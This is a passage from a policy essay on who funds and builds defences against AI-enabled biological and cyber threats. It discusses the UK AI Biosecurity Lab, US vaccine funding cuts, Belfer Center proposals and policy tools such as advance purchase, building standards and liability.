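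The comparison assumes that the independent models are equally good. A small country's own model might be easier to compromise than one from a leading company, and 100 separate developers would give thieves 100 places to steal dangerous abilities from. Two or three competing suppliers, with a simpler model kept on the defender's own computers for emergencies, might work better than either a monopoly or complete self-sufficiency.

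A company can stop providing network monitoring at any time, but it can't take back a patch that users have installed or a vaccine they have received. Governments that worry about depending on foreign AI could therefore use it to produce lasting defences, and rely on local staff or their own software for anything that has to run continuously. The lasting defences are also mostly the ones that outsiders can check.

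### When defence looks like preparation for attack

Rival states may not believe that research into new threats is defensive. Generous and colleagues want the United States to run very large studies of the threats that AI could create, because no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover. They argue that the country can't prepare for new weapons without looking for them. But a foreign government would see an American nuclear weapons laboratory proposing to search for new weapons.

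They acknowledge the risk of a "destabilizing arms race" only for a separate proposal to prepare many new means of attack so that the United States could always retaliate. But the research might also provoke an arms race, since a rival can't tell from outside whether a discovery will lead to a defence or a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but permits research for protective purposes, and it has no inspection system to tell weapons work from protective research. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. This history gives governments reason to be suspicious of a secret laboratory where AI designs altered viruses, even if the purpose is to test vaccines against them.

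Even the finished defence can cause alarm. Moulange's proposal to give soldiers broad vaccines in advance is meant to discourage attacks, but an army that intended to release a disease would also vaccinate its own troops first. Giving the same vaccine to civilians, and offering it to other countries, would make the peaceful explanation more believable. Respirators and air filters raise fewer suspicions because making them doesn't require creating a pathogen.

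In software, publishing patches is a fairly convincing sign of good intentions, because a government that repairs a flaw in a widely used program loses the chance to exploit it against others. A rival might still suspect that the government had kept the most useful flaws secret.

If a laboratory published every dangerous alteration it had studied, it would reassure rival states about its work, but terrorists could also learn from what it published. Governments could instead let foreign scientists inspect the work in confidence, and publish the vaccine without the experiments that showed which viruses it needed to stop.

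## Who builds and pays for the defences?

A vaccine that rival governments trust still costs money to test, make and store, and somebody has to pay before anyone knows whether the world will need it. Markets rarely fund this kind of protection, and governments tend to fund it only in the months after a disaster.

### Why markets supply too little protection

Suppose, with invented figures, that air filters for an office cost £10,000. On average, they would prevent £2,000 of illness among the owner's staff and £30,000 among people those staff would otherwise have infected. The filters are worth more than three times their price, but the owner would lose £8,000 by installing them because they can't charge the other people who benefit. Economists call a benefit like this a public good, because it is hard to exclude anyone from it and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection available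 to others.

Some defences are closer to ordinary purchases. A bank that repairs its own systems gets most of the benefit, and a respirator protects its wearer. Open-source software is more like air filters, which also protect people who didn't pay for them. A company that earns billions from a website can download the latest PHP fix even if it paid nothing towards it, which helps explain why the PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee.

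The rarity of pandemics makes the problem worse. The Belfer Center points out in *Deterrence by Resilience* that pandemic drugs often have no market between pandemics, although developing one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a drug cost $500 million to develop and had a one-in-five chance of being useful before its patent expired, the company would have to earn $2.5 billion during the pandemic to break even on average, without counting its failed drugs. It would also have to believe that governments facing mass deaths would let it charge that much.

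Governments can pay for defences that markets won't, but voters can't see the disasters those defences prevent. A programme that cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% would be very valuable. But even without it, about 82% of decades would pass without a catastrophe, so a politician who cancelled it would probably leave office before anyone noticed a difference.

American disease monitoring follows what Belfer calls a boom-and-bust pattern. The government built a national wastewater network with emergency money during Covid-19. The network has given four to seven days' warning of rises in cases, but it covers only about 42% of the population and has never had permanent funding.

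### Cheap designs and expensive factories

AI could make this shortage of money more obvious. If design accounts for 10% of the cost of developing and supplying a vaccine, making design free would cut the total by only 10%. If AI also produces ten times as many promising candidates, a funder who wants to test them all needs ten times the trial budget. AI can help choose which to test, but the trials will still need funding.

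Manufacturing is a similar problem. Belfer says that after regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines, it took about another year to make enough for the whole American population. It expects the step from discovery to mass production to become the main weakness as AI speeds up design.

Buildings take longer still. In June 2025 the British government announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, on a site that already has secure animal-disease laboratories. It should open in the financial year 2033–34, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*. By then, if open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, attackers will have gained access to the capabilities of many generations of restricted AI.

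### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is also funding the cheaper, faster part of the work. On 24 October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster.

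OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, which should let it hire and act more freely than a government department. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees this as part of a British strategy of creating new institutions outside existing departments. The lab will still work with the government's public health, animal health and defence laboratories. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and decide how to regulate drugs designed by AI. This last task could matter a lot, because designing a drug faster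 saves little time if the regulator doesn't know how to assess it.

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies are contributing credits for free use of their models, not cash. The lab could use the credits to search sequencing data for unfamiliar pathogens or compare thousands of possible antibodies, but not to pay a nurse, buy chemicals or rent a factory.

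If the lab's projects need £4 of cash for every £1 of AI, its £100 million of public money will support only £25 million of AI use, leaving up to £175 million of credits unspent. It could use all the credits only if AI cost twice as much as everything else in its projects. Credits may cost the companies less than their face value, and they give the lab a reason to build its work around those companies' products. The trusted access may be worth more than the credits, since the lab couldn't get access to a restricted model just by paying for it.

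The public money, about $134 million, is modest by the standards of vaccine development. The American government committed up to $955 million to developing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, including its largest trial, on top of what it paid for doses. The lab could therefore help find a good candidate, but somebody else would have to pay for most of the testing. The same package includes another £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures, Eastern Eye reports, and the Cabinet Office hopes philanthropists will add to the lab's budget.

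At the launch, Stan noted that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date, or said how many years the £100 million had to last. The government does not seem to have announced any of these by the end of November.

### American cuts

The United States has withdrawn money from some of the work that Britain wants to speed up. On 5 August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It cancelled contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech and turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let some nearly finished contracts continue and said its other uses of mRNA would not change. In May it had already revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for a Moderna bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine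 contracts*.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as Covid-19 and flu. He promised to move the money to broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. Such vaccines would be very useful against an attack, but his reason for the cuts is weak. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was highly effective in its first large trial. Its protection against infection faded as the virus changed, but its protection against severe illness lasted longer.

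Speed is also the main attraction of mRNA in an emergency, because a factory can switch to a new antigen without growing the virus. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as one of its alternatives, but manufacturers usually have to grow the virus to make them. Wendy Parmet, who directs a health law centre at Northeastern University, told Bloomberg Government that the decision was one of many undermining the country's present and future vaccine infrastructure.

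HHS made a much larger cut to state and local health departments, withdrawing $11.4 billion in 2025, according to Belfer. That is about 85 times the British government's contribution to its new lab. About $8.9 billion of the cut was tied to grants for laboratories and outbreak detection. Much of the money dated from the Covid-19 emergency, which the government said was over, but health departments were also using the grants to improve testing for measles and bird flu. A federal court ordered the government to restore the money to 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues, but the order does not cover the other states.

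Current US spending on biodefence is hard to total because the money passes through so many budgets. Belfer names eight agencies or groups of agencies that share biological monitoring alone. Some programmes continue, including a $50 million prize for better ways to deliver vaccines.

### Paying for readiness between emergencies

Belfer's main proposals are meant to protect money and capacity during years without a crisis. Its early-warning fund would receive mandatory funding, so it would not have to compete with other programmes every year, and agencies could sign five- to ten-year contracts. A company is more likely to buy sequencing machines and train staff for a ten-year contract than for a one-year grant. A later Congress could still abolish the fund, but it would have to change the law rather than quietly leave the money out of a budget.

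For manufacturing, Belfer proposes a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Since 1951, American airlines in the fleet have promised aircraft and crews for military emergencies in return for a share of the military's ordinary business. The government has used the fleet three times, most recently for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. Companies in the new reserve would commit part of their laboratories, computing power, development teams and factories, perhaps about 10%, in exchange for guaranteed government contracts, whether or not an emergency came.

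Keeping vaccine factories in reserve, as the military does with airlines, is attractive because the factories would make useful products in the meantime and their staff would stay in practice. The military can easily give airlines business because it needs to move people every year. It paid airlines in the reserve between $1.3 billion and $2.1 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. The government would have to find something similar, such as seasonal flu vaccines, to buy from vaccine factories in years without an emergency.

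A 10% share could also be too small. If the companies in the reserve could make 100 million doses a month at full capacity, 10% would be 10 million. Making two doses each for 330 million people would then take five and a half years, compared with less than seven months at full capacity. Belfer proposes several levels of activation, and the highest would have to use far more than 10% of capacity.

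Belfer also proposes speeding up clinical trials, the slowest scientific step in the Covid-19 response. At the peak of the pandemic, fewer than 1% of American hospital patients with Covid-19 were in a randomised trial, and many trials were too small to give a clear answer. Under the proposal, hospitals with more than 100 beds that take part in federal health insurance programmes would have to keep a permanent trial office. The government would agree payment terms in advance.

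British experience suggests this could work. The RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments in ordinary National Health Service hospitals. Approval to enrol patients took a median of eight days, compared with 115 days across European countries. Completing contracts for priority trials took five days, down from 196 before the pandemic. The same speed would be harder to achieve in America, where hospitals belong to many separate owners. Hospital trial offices would help more with treatments than with vaccines, which researchers mostly test on healthy people.

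### What donors have promised

Companies and charities have also promised money, but their promises are much easier to find than records of their spending. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced $200 million in grants, credits and technical support over four years. This has to cover education and agriculture as well as health, so only part of it can go to vaccines. Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in Britain, Stan reports. In October 2025 OpenAI's charitable foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

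Adding these sums would be misleading, because they mix cash with credits and defence with other causes. There seems to be no public total for what donors have spent on using AI to harden society. Belfer welcomes the gift from Anthropic and the Gates Foundation but thinks philanthropy can't support readiness on a national scale or shift quickly enough to meet the needs of a crisis.

There is also little evidence about what the spending achieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports building societal resilience because other safeguards will fail to prevent some harm. Its examples include strengthening critical infrastructure and helping institutions respond to new threats. But it finds that evidence on how well such measures work is still limited.

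Some of that evidence would be cheap to collect. A city that plans to put filters in 1,000 schools over several years could choose the first 500 by lottery and compare their sickness absences with those at the schools still waiting. The city would pay for the filters anyway, and the results would help other cities decide whether to buy them.

### Choosing a policy for each failure

Governments have several ways to correct these failures, and each suits a different one:

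| Policy | Failure it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance purchase | Nobody buys the product in quiet years | Buyers must describe what they want in advance |
| Standing manufacturing capacity | Production grows too slowly in an emergency | It costs money every year |
| Building standards | Owners pay while other people benefit | Old buildings change slowly |
| Liability | Companies don't pay for harm they help to cause | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
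| Mandatory security duties | Careless companies undercut careful ones | A duty doesn't supply staff or money |

In an advance purchase, a government promises to buy a product if somebody succeeds in making it. The promised payment has to cover the risk of failure. If development costs $500 million and half of such projects fail, a company needs to expect at least $1 billion from success, before counting the cost of making the doses. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Those buyers knew which disease they wanted to prevent. Nobody can specify exactly what a vaccine against an unknown virus should be, but governments could still promise to buy one that protects against a whole group of viruses, or a respirator comfortable enough to wear all day. Belfer proposes adding payments at earlier stages,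 such as the end of phase 2 trials, which would help small companies that can't wait years for a final payment.

Building standards are a good way to provide clean air because they make every owner pay, so no landlord loses business by acting first. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a building should supply to each person when the risk of infection is high. It is voluntary unless a government adopts it. If a city applied it only to new buildings and replaced 2% of its buildings a year, covering them all would take 50 years. Progress would be much faster if the city also applied it to major renovations and paid for schools and hospitals to go first.

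Liability works best when harm is fairly common and a court can trace its cause, as when a supplier's neglected flaw exposes a hospital's records. It is a weak deterrent against negligence that could cause a catastrophe. If a company worth $10 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, it could pay for only 1% of the damage, so even the threat of bankruptcy would give it too little reason to be careful. Liability can also discourage defence, because a manufacturer might refuse to supply an emergency vaccine if claims over one rare side effect could bankrupt it. American law already protects manufacturers from most such claims in a declared emergency. Belfer proposes similar protection for AI companies that pass independent audits and take other precautions, though this would motivate only companies that otherwise expected to be liable.

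Legal duties help where customers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. From December 2027 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most products with digital components to fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. This should leave fewer owners with equipment that nobody will repair, although an industrial controller may run for 20 or 30 years. The American bill on screening DNA orders is based on the same reasoning. A duty helps less when it falls on a small waterworks with nobody to carry it out, so governments would also have to provide money or a shared security team.

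### Countries without a programme

Most countries have nothing like the British lab or the American vaccine agencies. The public-goods problem also exists between countries. Suppose a monitoring network costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 100 countries. Each country gains $50 million, so none has a financial reason to build the network alone. If one country would instead suffer a quarter of the harm, it would gain $1.25 billion, so it could pay for the whole network and still benefit.

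Large, rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to protect others, and the American retreat from global health harms Americans too. The United States has left the World Health Organization and withdrawn health staff from abroad. Belfer says this has made it harder for the government to get the information it needs to trace an outbreak, and recommends that the country rejoin the WHO's data-sharing arrangements.

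Software fixes and vaccine designs are cheap to share, but each vaccine dose has to be manufactured, and governments that buy in advance can make other countries wait. When rich countries order vaccines early, they could reserve a share for countries that can't afford to do so. Those doses would also help protect people elsewhere, because fewer infections give the virus fewer chances to spread and mutate. Weak computer security in one country also puts others at risk, since attackers often break into poorly protected machines there and use them to attack targets abroad.

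Detecting outbreaks depends heavily on the countries that can least afford it. International rules require governments to report dangerous outbreaks, but nobody can enforce them, and a country that reports one may lose trade and tourism. Belfer proposes that the United States help high-risk regions build monitoring that does not rely on national governments to disclose what they find, though some governments might see that as spying.

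Scientists may be easier to persuade. GISAID, an international database of pathogen genomes, lets contributors keep rights over their data and requires users to credit them. Its founders wanted these rules to encourage researchers in poorer countries, who had worried that others would take credit for their work. More than 42,000 researchers have used it to collaborate.

A country that reports an outbreak early can lose trade, and credit for its scientists doesn't make up for that, so richer countries could also promise compensation. Every other country would gain from the extra days of warning.
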